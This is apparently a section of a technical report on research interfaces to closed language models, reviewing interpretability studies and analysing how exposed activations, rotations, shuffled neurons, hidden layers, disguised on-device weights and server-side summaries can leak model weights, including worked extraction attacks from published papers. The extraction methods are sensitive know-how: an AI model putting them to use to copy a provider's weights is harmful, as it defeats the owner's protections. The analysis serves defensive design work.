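Findings about single attention heads are the hardest to reach from the residual stream. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for exploring heads and use it to study several in Claude Haiku 3.5. One head in the middle layers seemed to link places, people and teams, but in an unexpected way. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

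The researchers suspected that the head looks for items that don't belong. They generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country, though one of the five is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then looked for the cause in the head's queries and keys. They computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted the averages, and measured the cosine between each query and key, which is −1 for opposite vectors. A country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

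A researcher with only residual access would probably have missed this. The stream shows that a country and its cities are similar, but not that a head treats them as opposites. With write access, the researcher could replace the foreign city's vector and watch the attention sublayer's output at the country token. That might reveal that the layer as a whole responds to the foreign city, but many heads contribute to the output, and the researcher would need to suspect the behaviour before testing for it. Luger and colleagues suspected it after looking at the head's attention patterns on ordinary text.

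A follow-up experiment shows where access to the stream would have helped. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was usually higher than that for the other 51 African countries, with a median of 0.27. The word "a" mattered because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to it from the name of a Zambian charity. A sparse autoencoder on the stream could have shown the information about Zambia arriving at "a", and overwriting the charity's vector could have confirmed its source. Identifying the two heads required component-level access.

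The explanation of this head is incomplete. Many of the ordinary texts that activate it don't clearly fit the pattern, and the researchers think they have isolated only part of what it does with places.

Another head in the study shows why researchers want to see attention patterns on a wide range of text. Earlier work had found that it helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they could not see in individual examples. A residual-only researcher could study what this layer does to years, but could not learn that one head does all three jobs.

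Some of this work used weights as well as activations. The researchers passed the directions of learned features through a head's query and key matrices to check whether the head treats different concepts alike. Component-level access would support this step even if the interface never returned a weight, because researchers could use that access to solve for the matrices.

### Two hundred neurons

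Neurons are different because researchers can approximate many of them from outside the layer. The main evidence that neurons are useful in their own right comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They compared several ways of dividing Llama 3.1 8B into parts to find which gave the smallest circuits. A circuit is a set of parts sufficient to produce a certain behaviour.

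The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to pick the most influential parts, then tested them on 40 others. To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and checked whether the model still scored the right verb above the wrong one by the usual margin. They also fixed the circuit itself, leaving the rest of the model alone, to see whether that margin disappeared.

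Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries of the MLP's output. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives it a meaning that the output's entries lack. When they measured influence with an improved method called RelP, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour. RelP takes one backward pass through a simplified model in which the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the SiLU function stay fixed. The researchers also found that it performed best among methods of its kind on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for locating circuits.

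A residual-only researcher would train sparse autoencoders on the stream or on MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues found that neurons matched the circuits built from autoencoder features in size and accuracy, so the factor of 100 does not measure what this researcher would lose. Neurons still have the advantage that they need no training and leave nothing out, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs each activation imperfectly. In the comparison, the autoencoder circuits could include this reconstruction error as a separate component. A residual-only researcher would also need gradients to build such circuits efficiently.

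The group's second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected direction. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

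The researchers could probably have found the reasoning steps with residual access. An earlier Anthropic study had found the same kinds of group in a Claude model using transcoders that span several layers, which need the inputs and outputs of the MLPs but not their neurons. The groups also make the steps look clearer in the neurons than they are, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the earlier result.

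The single neuron in layer 23 is harder to find from the stream, but once it is found, switching it off is easy to imitate. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 and its column of W_down is (1, 2), so it adds (3, 6) to the stream. Subtracting (3, 6) just after the MLP has exactly the same effect as switching the neuron off. The researcher only needs to know the direction (1, 2), which a transcoder can often approximate.

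### Neurons inside transcoders

Many transcoder features are the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It compared each feature's input and output directions with those of every neuron in the MLP, and counted a match when both directions had a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

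Matching features were a minority of each transcoder's dictionary but fired far more often than the others. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 256,000 features had a match for 93% of the neurons. Matches were much rarer in early layers, where their share of activations started near zero.

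A researcher with residual-only access can therefore recover much of what the interface leaves out by training a transcoder on a late layer. Recognising which features are neurons is harder, because Shabalin and Piotrowski used the MLP's weights to find the matches. But their results suggest a way to do it without the weights, because when they trained transcoders from different random starting points, neuron features tended to reappear while the others varied. With 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features the test was less reliable, as only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features matched neurons.

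The result also matters for leakage, because training a transcoder reveals the rough directions of many of the original neurons, even though the transcoder has a different design from the MLP it imitates. A cosine of 0.7 is still far from recovery, because about half of the vector's squared length lies in other directions.

The study also compared neurons and transcoders as research tools. The researchers kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained one matrix to correct the MLP's output. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, but the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output vectors more accurately. Much of what transcoders learn may therefore help to reconstruct those vectors without affecting the model's predictions.

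Transcoders were far better than neurons at picking up specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron almost never was. The neurons had scored well on the usual statistical test of detection, so that test can be very misleading on its own.

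Individual neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the researchers looked only at the strongest activations. Over a wider range of activations, neurons were harder to interpret, since many respond weakly to several unrelated things. Direct access to neurons therefore shows the computation in late layers more faithfully than transcoders do and requires no training, but it doesn't generally make it easier to understand what the model represents.

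### Whether open models can stand in

Both of these neuron studies used open models, even though Piotrowski works at Anthropic and Shabalin was a fellow there. Using open models is reasonable for questions about language models in general, such as whether neurons form small circuits. It is less clear whether findings about an open model apply to a particular closed model. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe a field split between developers who study their own models in private and academics who study small open models and hope the results carry over.

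In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They scored each model's answer by subtracting the logprob of "no" from that of "yes", then deleted one sentence of the passage at a time and recorded how much the score changed. If deleting a sentence lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.4, that sentence contributed 1.1.

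For each pair of models, they calculated the fraction of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's could explain. A value of 1 means one model's results perfectly predict the other's, and 0 means they don't help predict them. The table gives the median across pairs.

| Comparison | All pairs of models | One open, one closed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the answers | 0.718 | 0.669 |
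| Contributions of sentences | 0.451 | 0.404 |

Models that agreed on the answer often differed in which sentences led to it. Measurement noise explains little of this, because repeating the measurements on the same model gave values of at least 0.913. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for contributions fell to 0.168.

The gap between the two rows comes partly from mixing questions whose correct answer is "yes" with those whose correct answer is "no". Two models that both get most answers right will have high scores on one group and low scores on the other, which makes them look very similar. On "yes" questions, the medians were 0.498 for scores and 0.428 for contributions. On "no" questions, they were 0.407 and 0.429. Agreement on contributions is therefore not especially low compared with agreement on scores, but both are too low for researchers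 to treat one model as a copy of another.

An open model can still be a good guide to a closed one in some cases. The researchers used Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open substitute they had for GPT-4o, to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple rule based on shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help distinguish the prompts where it was a good guide from those where it wasn't.

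In the same experiments, attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median agreement of 0.904, but they explained almost none of the variation in which sentences affected the answer, with a median of 0.002. Deleting sentences is therefore a better way to see what a closed model's answer depends on, and it needs no internal access. But Chlenski and colleagues combined the patterns into one importance score for each piece of text, so their result is weak evidence about studies of single heads. The odd-one-out head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, has a specific function that such an average would hide.

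The study does not test whether circuits carry over from open to closed models. Deleting text shows which parts of the input matter, but the researchers warn that it may not suit claims about circuits. They also used only tasks with a few fixed answers. In the state-capitals experiment, researchers found similar groups of components in Llama and a Claude model. This is limited evidence that circuits carry over, but one task cannot show how often they do.

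Checking a substitute also requires some access to the closed model. The comparison needs logprobs, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their logprobs weren't available. Without logprobs, a researcher can compare answers but can't measure how closely an open model matches the strength of each preference.

Researchers can't use open models to answer questions about how a particular closed model behaves, such as whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test or how much Mythos 5.2 reasons without writing it down. The same is true of investigations of real incidents. Lindsey writes that these often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. Researchers can usually study the first question through the residual stream and the second by changing the input. They would need heads and neurons to find out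 which part of the model produced the behaviour.

Anthropic has already published a little data of that kind. The public version of HeadVis covers every head of the open model Gemma 3 1B and a selection of heads from Claude Haiku 3.5. Visitors can browse precomputed results for the Claude heads, but they can't run the model on their own text.

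## Does disguising or withholding some values protect the weights?

Disguising or withholding some values doesn't protect the weights much, unless it also ruins the research. If a provider rotates the residual stream or reorders the neurons in a fixed, secret way, an attacker can still build a working copy of the model. Random noise averages out over enough tokens. A disguise that changes with every text protects somewhat better, but it stops researchers from comparing readings across texts. Hiding whole layers keeps their exact weights secret, although an attacker can train replacements for them.

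Nobody appears to have tested these protections on a research interface, so the arguments below follow from the block's formulas, except those credited to a named paper. The closest experiments involve models that run partly on devices the developer doesn't trust. For example, a developer might hide or disguise some of the weights of a model installed on customers' phones, where customers can watch the intermediate values.

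### Noise and coarse rounding

Suppose the provider of the 70B model adds random noise to every pre-activation, and the noise is as large as the pre-activations themselves. The formula for rounding errors also applies to this noise. It implies that an attacker could predict new pre-activations to within 10% after 827,000 tokens and to within 1% after 82 million. Even the larger number is below the 500 million activations that some researchers use to train a single autoencoder.

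Adding noise to the activations can hurt researchers more than attackers, because an attacker needs only averages over many tokens. A linear probe trained on thousands of examples would also still work, but a study of why one head attends from "Madrid" to "Messi" would fail unless the researcher could repeat the prompt many times and average the readings.

Noise on the stream is harder for the attacker to deal with, because errors in the inputs bias least squares and more tokens don't remove the bias. If a neuron has one input of typical size 1 and a weight of 2, adding noise of typical size 1 to the input makes least squares return a weight of about 1. An attacker who knows the size of the noise can correct this. In this example, half the variance in the readings is noise, so the true weight is twice the estimate. The provider would find it hard to keep the size of the noise secret, since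 researchers need it to interpret their results.

Cryptographers build secure systems from noisy linear equations, using a problem called Learning with Errors, but the numbers in those equations also wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, without the wrapping, least squares solves the equations efficiently under mild conditions. An interface could wrap its readings too, for example by returning only the last digit. A researcher who saw a 3 couldn't tell whether it stood for 3, 13 or 23.

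Even a coarsely rounded activation reveals a lot about the weights. Suppose an interface returns only the sign of the pre-activation for the neuron with weights (2, 3). The input (0, 1) gives a plus, so the second weight is positive. The input (1, −0.6) gives a plus and (1, −0.7) gives a minus, so the first weight is between 0.6 and 0.7 times the second. More inputs narrow this range further. Signs never reveal the length of the row, because weights of (4, 6) would give the same signs, but that is only one unknown number per row.

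Recovering full 16-bit weights from only the signs of activations would take at least 16 times as many tokens, or 131,072 instead of 8,192 for W_gate. A researcher could still find which texts activate a neuron, but could not measure the strength of the activation, which is needed to trace a circuit.

### A secret rotation of the stream

If the provider multiplied every stream vector by a secret orthogonal matrix Q before returning it, an attacker could still copy the model. Solving for the gate matrix would give W_gate Qᵀ instead of W_gate, but every matrix would come out in the same rotated basis, so together they would form a complete model that behaves exactly like the original.

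In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) define several levels of security for disguised weights. They consider the weakest level, which requires only that nobody recover the original weight values, too weak to be useful in practice. A secret rotation offers roughly this level of protection.

A fixed rotation would barely hinder researchers, because probes, steering vectors and autoencoders work in any basis. Researchers would lose only findings about individual coordinates. The rotation doesn't change how the model computes, which is why it does researchers little harm and also gives no protection against attackers.

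Using a different rotation in each layer would complicate the recovery of W_down, because subtracting one stream reading from the next would no longer give the MLP's output. If Q₁ is the rotation before the MLP and Q₂ the rotation after it, the readings satisfy

```
Q₂x″_t = (Q₂Q₁ᵀ)(Q₁x′_t) + (Q₂W_down) a_t
```

The attacker knows Q₁x′_t, a_t and Q₂x″_t, so the equation is still linear in the two unknown matrices. Solving it for the 70B model takes 36,864 tokens, compared with 28,672 without the rotations.

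Giving each research group its own rotation wouldn't stop groups from pooling their readings. If two groups ran the same 8,192 tokens, they could solve for the rotation that turns one group's readings into the other's.

Using a new rotation for every text would seriously hinder the attack, but a single text of 8,192 tokens still provides enough equations to solve for all the matrices that read the residual stream. A probe trained on one text would also fail on the next, so the provider would ruin most research without stopping the attack.

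### Shuffled neurons

Putting the neurons in a fixed, secret order protects the weights even less. The attacker recovers all three MLP matrices in the same shuffled order, and the copy works as well as the original. The shuffling doesn't hurt researchers. If the provider shuffled the pre-activations and the activations differently, the attacker could match them up, because only the right combination satisfies a = φ(p) × c on every token.

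Reshuffling the neurons for every text fails against long texts, as with rotations. Reshuffling them for every token would prevent researchers from telling which neuron produced which value, so they could not study neurons. The shuffled values would also still leak information about the weights. The total of the pre-activations doesn't depend on their order, so it gives a linear equation in the sum of all the neurons' weights. The total of their cubes gives an equation that depends on the individual rows of the weight matrix, which an attacker might be able to separate.

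### Values shown only after the nonlinear function

Withholding a head's scores and showing only its attention pattern gives the weights little protection, because taking logarithms undoes the softmax. Withholding the two projections of a gated MLP and showing only the neuron activations is more promising. Each activation is a product of two unknown factors, so least squares no longer finds W_gate and W_up.

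An attacker could narrow the search for those rows, though. They could multiply a neuron's activation on each token by the table of products u′_a u′_b of the input's entries, average these tables over many tokens, and subtract the part that doesn't depend on the neuron's weights. If the inputs had a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, the result would be a table built from just two vectors, the neuron's rows of W_gate and W_up. From it, the attacker could find the plane that contains both rows, which would leave four unknown numbers per neuron instead of 2d. Real inputs aren't bell-shaped, so this would probably give only a starting point for a search. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

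W_down, which makes up about 27% of the 70B model, gets no protection because the attacker can still solve for it from the activations and the stream. An attacker with write access can also undo the protection of the other two matrices by using two runs with opposite inputs to separate the factors.

Researchers would lose little under this rule. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons consisted of neuron activations, though finding them efficiently also took gradients. For read-only access to a gated model, this restriction seems to offer the best tradeoff in this section, but the protection it gives depends entirely on how hard the search is.

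TaylorMLP illustrates the risk of relying on a known nonlinear function to hide weights. This scheme lets customers run a language model on their own machines without seeing its MLP weights, though the model can take up to eight times as long to run. It replaces the nonlinear function with a Taylor series, a sum of powers whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at one point. The developer multiplies each secret weight by several of these derivatives and publishes the products. The function is public, but the point where the derivatives are taken depends on a secret bias.

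Yang and colleagues broke the scheme by dividing one published number by another, which cancels the weight. Suppose the weight is 2 and, leaving out constant factors, two of the derivatives are 0.6 and 0.3. The published numbers are then 1.2 and 0.6. Their ratio is the same as that of the derivatives, 0.6/0.3 = 2, whatever the weight is. The attacker finds the point where the known function's derivatives have that ratio, sees that the first derivative there is 0.6, and divides 1.2 by 0.6 to get the weight.

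The attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values in tests on six OPT and Llama 2 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The few failures came from numerical instability, because some ratios of derivatives fluctuate sharply away from zero. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary 20-core computer, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

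The attack needed no related public model, so it is more relevant to closed models than most of the experiments below. An interface would have the same flaw as TaylorMLP if it showed both a neuron's activation and its gradient with respect to the linear branch c. That gradient is φ(p), so dividing the activation by it would give c.

### Layers kept dark

A provider could also show most layers in full and withhold everything inside a few others. If it hid 8 consecutive layers of the 70B model's 80, the attacker could solve for the weights in the other 72 and would lack about 6.8 billion weights. But the attacker would still see the residual stream entering and leaving the withheld layers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *TBNet* that an attacker who sees a hidden layer's inputs and outputs can train a substitute for it. Training eight layers this way should be far easier than imitating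 all 80 from text.

*TBNet* lets values flow into the hidden part of the model but never back out. A research interface could do the same by showing only the layers up to a certain depth. Researchers could then study how the model represents a question but not how it produces an answer. Withholding layers in the middle would instead interrupt circuits. If the model computed "Texas" in the withheld layers, a researcher would see the result but not how the model reached it. The researcher could get around this by training a substitute for the missing layers, but an attacker could use the same substitute.

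The best evidence on hiding part of a model comes from Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*. They reviewed 15 designs that run part of a neural network inside a protected area of the processor and the rest on an exposed graphics chip. They sorted ten into five types and attacked one design of each type, using three image classifiers and four datasets.

The attacker had a public model of the same kind, the weights that the design left exposed, and the victim's answers to a set of queries less than 1% the size of the victim's training set. They copied the exposed weights into the public model and trained it on the answers. The table compares the resulting copies with those made by an attacker who had no exposed weights. The third column gives the average over all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, and the last gives the result for ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10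 image dataset.

| Design | What it hides | Accuracy relative to hiding everything | Accuracy on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model hidden | everything | 1.00× | 19.9% |
| SOTER | a random 20% of layers | 3.76× | 92.6% |
| Magnitude | the largest 1% of weights | 3.91× | 89.9% |
| DarkneTZ | the last layer | 3.92× | 87.6% |
| Serdab | the first four layers | 4.03× | 93.9% |
| ShadowNet | nonlinear layers, with the other weights disguised | 4.28× | 91.6% |
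| No protection | nothing | 4.28× | 95.9% |

SOTER also multiplied the exposed layers by secret numbers, but this added little protection. ShadowNet shuffled and transformed its exposed weights, but the attacker used the public model to recover 95% of them.

Hiding more of the model helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to tell how much is enough. Making one classifier's exposed weights useless by hiding its last layers would require hiding all of the computation for two of the datasets and 39% for the other two. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports similar results, with copies 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the baseline.

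According to both papers, the problem is that the developers trained the whole model on private data before dividing it, so every part carried private information. The papers propose exposing only an unchanged public model and training small private additions to run in the protected area. In the 2023 tests, this cut the attacker's relative accuracy to 1.23. This solution isn't available to the developer of a closed model trained from scratch, who has no public model to expose.

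The table probably overstates the danger for such a model, because the attacker could fill every gap with weights from a closely related public model, and most closed models have no public model that close. In the earlier experiment with Qwen3-8B, exact copies of half the layers performed barely better than guessing until they were trained further. On the other hand, the attacker in the 2023 study trained only on the model's final answers, while someone using a research interface would also have the true values on both sides of each gap.

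### Disguised weights on a customer's device

Other designs expose all the large matrices but disguise them. The graphics chip multiplies by the disguised weights, and the protected area corrects the result. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why the disguises tend to be weak. Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the matrix well, but removing their effect would take the protected area as much computation as the original multiplication. To reduce that computation, designers instead shuffle or rescale the columns of a matrix, change a few of its entries, or add a low-rank matrix.

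None of these methods hides the directions of the columns. Shuffling and rescaling don't change them, and changing a few entries changes them only slightly. Adding a low-rank matrix changes them only within a few directions, which the attacker can find and discard. Suppose a design adds an unknown multiple of (1, 1) to each column. The columns (2, 3) and (5, 1) might become (9, 10) and (7, 3). The first entry minus the second is still −1 in one column and 4 in the other, so this part of the matrix is still exposed.

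Zhou and colleagues built one attack that covers every combination of these disguises. The attacker collects several differently disguised versions of the same weights, removes the low-rank part, and matches the columns to those of the public model that the developer fine-tuned to make the secret one. The attacker then trains the result on at most 1% of the task data. The researchers tested the attack on two Qwen2.5 language models, the older text model BERT and an image classifier, with ten combinations of model and task. Against six disguises, the copies averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy. The attacker would have reached 91.1% with the undisguised weights and 62.5% without the secret weights.

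ArrowCloak, the strongest published disguise they broke, dates from 2025 and was a response to an attack on earlier designs. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues had broken it separately a month before, without querying the model. They matched at least 99.92% of the shuffled columns across six combinations of model and task. Masks of higher rank weakened their attack on BERT, whose width is 768. Raising the rank from 64 to 512 reduced the copy's agreement with the original from 95.5% to 48.1%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers, but they still recovered 99.98% of the secret order.

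Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes several rows and columns together. Against this disguise, their attack averaged 62.2%, no better than having no weights. But they tested the disguise only against the attack it was designed to stop, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak looked just as good against the attack its designers had in mind.

As with the partitioned models, these attackers had a related public model to match against, and they were recovering what fine-tuning had added. Someone reading activations from a model trained from scratch would have no related public model, but wouldn't need one, because the true inputs and outputs determine the weights directly.

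### SLIP and masks that the owner removes

SLIP, a protocol that Refael and colleagues introduced to stop attackers from solving for a layer's weights, also hides the activations. A trusted server keeps the few largest components of a weight matrix and gives the rest to an untrusted device, which does most of the computation. The server uses modular arithmetic to add a random mask to each activation before sending it to the device.

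Suppose the numbers wrap at 100, the activation is 7, and a weight of 7 is split into 3, held by the device, and 4, held by the server. The server picks a random mask, 58, and sends 7 + 58 = 65. The device multiplies this by 3 to get 195, which wraps to 95, and returns the result. The server has already computed the mask's contribution, 3 × 58 = 174, which wraps to 74. It subtracts 74 from 95 to get 21, then adds its own share, 4 × 7 = 28. The total is 49, the full weight (7) times the activation (7). The device received only 65, which would have been equally likely for any activation.

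*SLIP-SEC* (2025) proves that this exchange reveals nothing to the device beyond the model's input, its output and the weights the device already holds. A second version of the protocol also detects a device that returns false results, with a negligible chance of error. The proofs assume that the server draws a fresh, uniformly random mask every time and that all arithmetic wraps around. The proofs don't cover attacks through ordinary queries or implementation flaws such as weak random numbers.

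The proofs also assume that the split is "safe", meaning that the exposed weights give an attacker no real advantage over querying the model. Refael and colleagues present this as a hypothesis with experimental support. Removing fewer than ten components from certain matrices in a single block raised a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 10 to thousands. They also tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by fine-tuning it on a public dataset. This failed when they exposed 92% to 97.5% of the model and worked better when they exposed more.

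Those tests don't cover an attacker who has a public model related to the secret one. SLIP exposes the original matrix minus a low-rank matrix. Zhou and colleagues did not test SLIP, but their results show that low-rank disguises are weak against such an attacker.

Fresh masks also require a lot of computation, because the server has to multiply each one by the exposed weights in advance. Saini and colleagues group SLIP with several systems that mask values this way, and they broke a similar system that saved time by combining masks from a small stored set. Refael and colleagues estimate that SLIP takes 222 milliseconds per step for a simplified model the size of Llama 2 7B, but that estimate seems to rely on the same shortcut, with 50 stored vectors. A version of SLIP that used this shortcut would not meet the conditions of the proofs.

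Even a perfect implementation of SLIP would not work for a research interface. SLIP works because the untrusted device can do its computation without receiving any true activations, but a researcher whom the provider doesn't fully trust needs to read them. A researcher who received 65 instead of 7 could not recover the weights or learn anything else about the model.

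## Can the provider run the analysis and return only results?

A provider can run a researcher's experiment on its own machines and return only the result, which may be a million times smaller than the activations used to compute it. A small result can't leak much because it contains little information. But some ordinary summaries consist entirely of weights, so the provider has to control both what researchers can ask for and how much they receive in total.

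Many studies end in a few numbers or a short list. A researcher can test whether a head matters for a task by ablating it (switching it off) and measuring how much the model's preference for the right answer falls. They can test whether a layer represents a concept by training a probe and reporting its accuracy, or describe a neuron by collecting the 20 texts that activate it most. The activations are only an intermediate step in these studies, so they could stay with the provider.

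### A graph that runs beside the model

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to work this way for open models. Researchers write experiments with the NNsight library, and NDIF runs them on models it has already loaded. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B completes two sentences about which cities the Colosseum and the Louvre are in. The experiment copies an early layer's output from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", and the model then places the Louvre in Rome.

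NNsight records each operation in this experiment's Python code as a node in an intervention graph instead of running it immediately. Edges called getters bring values from the model into the graph, and setters carry values back. The Colosseum experiment needs one of each. The combined graph can't contain loops, so a value the experiment writes to the model can't affect the value it was computed from.

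NNsight then converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The server starts the model and, whenever the model reaches a module referenced in the graph, runs the nodes that need that module's value. It returns the values the researcher marked for saving and deletes every other value once no remaining node needs it.

The researcher chooses what to save, so the design allows small results but doesn't require them. In the Colosseum experiment, the researcher could save all 128,256 logits, only the word "Rome", or the copied vector itself, which has 4,096 entries.

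Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had a practical reason to keep results small, since moving activations over a network is slow. They compared NDIF with Petals, which sends hidden states to the researcher's computer for editing and then back to the model. NDIF was much faster at patching because it returned only a final measurement. Running the experiment remotely added little time. A patching experiment on Llama 3.1 70B took 2.4 seconds through NDIF and 2.0 seconds on a dedicated cluster, plus 44 seconds to load the model on the cluster.

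NDIF's server accepts only whitelisted operations and gives no direct access to a model's parameters, but the stated purpose of these rules is to stop researchers who share a model from interfering with each other. The paper names the lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation, and says that the design takes vendors' need for secrecy into account and that vendors could feasibly adopt it. It doesn't claim that the saved values conceal the weights, and it reports no test of whether they do.

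To protect a closed model's weights, a provider would have to block direct access to the parameters and also remove the NNsight feature that lets researchers apply one of the model's modules to a vector of their choice. NDIF's *nnsight*, the library's project page, demonstrates this feature with the logit lens. Applying a gate projection to the vector (1, 0, …, 0) would return every neuron's first weight, and repeating this for each of the d input dimensions would return the whole matrix.

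The library has also changed since the paper. According to NDIF, version 0.6.2 extracts the researcher's code and runs it directly in a separate thread, which waits whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. This is convenient for researchers, but a provider can check a graph node by node more easily than it can predict what Python code will do.

### When a summary consists of weights

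Suppose a researcher asks how well a layer's input predicts one neuron's pre-activation. The server fits a linear model to thousands of tokens and returns its coefficients. If the layer's input is (u₁, u₂) and the neuron's weights are (2, 3), the pre-activation is exactly 2u₁ + 3u₂, so the regression returns the weights themselves, 2 and 3.

The same request for every neuron in a layer would return all of W_gate. This summary leaks the matrix more efficiently than the raw activations do, because the researcher doesn't have to download the inputs or solve any equations.

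Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include a similar script among their examples. It runs on NDIF and trains a linear map from the output of one layer of Llama 3.1 405B to the output of the next, then logs the map's weights. A whole layer isn't linear, so the map only approximates it. But if someone changed the two hook points to the input and output of a gate projection, the same script would extract W_gate.

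The provider could withhold the coefficients and return only a score, but scores leak too. Suppose the server reports the average squared error of any linear rule that a researcher proposes, and suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated, with an average square of 1. For the neuron with weights (2, 3), the error of a rule with coefficients a and b is

```
error = (2 − a)² + (3 − b)²
```

The rule (0, 0) scores 13, (1, 0) scores 10 and (0, 1) scores 8. From these scores, the researcher can work out the formula's unknown weights, 2 and 3. Changing a from 0 to 1 lowers the error by 2w − 1, where w is the first weight. The error drops by 3, from 13 to 10, so the first weight is 2. Changing b from 0 to 1 lowers the error by 5, from 13 to 8, so by the same formula the second weight is 3. In a layer of width 8,192, the researcher needs 8,193 scores per neuron and also needs to know how the inputs are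 correlated.

Averaging over many texts doesn't hide individual readings either. If a neuron's average activation is 2.00 over 99 texts and 2.05 after the researcher adds one more, the new text's activation is 100 × 2.05 − 99 × 2.00 = 7. A rule that every average must cover at least 50 texts would not prevent this. If the provider rounded the averages to two decimal places, the researcher would know only that the activation is between about 6 and 8, but could repeat the calculation with other sets of texts to try to narrow that range.

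Even a probe for an outside concept can return an activation. A researcher normally trains a probe on labels such as "about France" and "not about France", but someone could instead label one token 1 and every other token 0. The least-squares coefficients would then be that token's activation multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the set of texts. The request would look like any other probe to a reviewer who saw only the ones and zeros.

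Lists of texts leak far less. A ranked list of 20 texts from a fixed collection of a million can take about 10¹²⁰ forms, so it holds at most 399 bits, or 50 bytes, compared with 16 KB for a neuron's row of W_gate. Publishing such a list for each of the 70B model's roughly 2.3 million neurons would release at most 115 MB of information, less than 0.1% of the size of the weights. This limit holds only if the provider chooses the texts once and omits the activations. A researcher who could submit new texts indefinitely would keep gaining information with each new ranking.

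As with raw readings, a summary can't leak more bits than it contains. An accuracy rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it holds less than 7 bits. Even with the best-designed experiments, someone would need about 170 billion such results to obtain all the 16-bit weights of the 70B model. Trained tools can hold far more. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for one layer of this model has about a billion weights, or 2.1 GB. A transcoder of that size would also be an approximate copy of an MLP. If researchers train such tools on the provider's machines, the tools should normally stay there.

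### A head-ablation study in numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know which heads of the 70B model help it make verbs agree with their subjects. The model has 5,120 heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers, and the researcher has 300 prompts of 30 tokens each. One common method replaces a head's output with its average over all the prompts, then measures how far the right verb's logit still exceeds the wrong one's. Testing every head on every prompt takes about 1.5 million runs.

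With raw access, the researcher would download every head's result on all 9,000 tokens, compute the averages, write them back into the model one head at a time and read the logits. With server-side analysis, the provider would run the computation and return only the effects. The table shows how much each version sends to the researcher.

| Values returned | Count | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
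| Every head's result on every token | 5.9 billion | 11.8 GB |
| All logits at the last token of every run | 197 billion | 394 GB |
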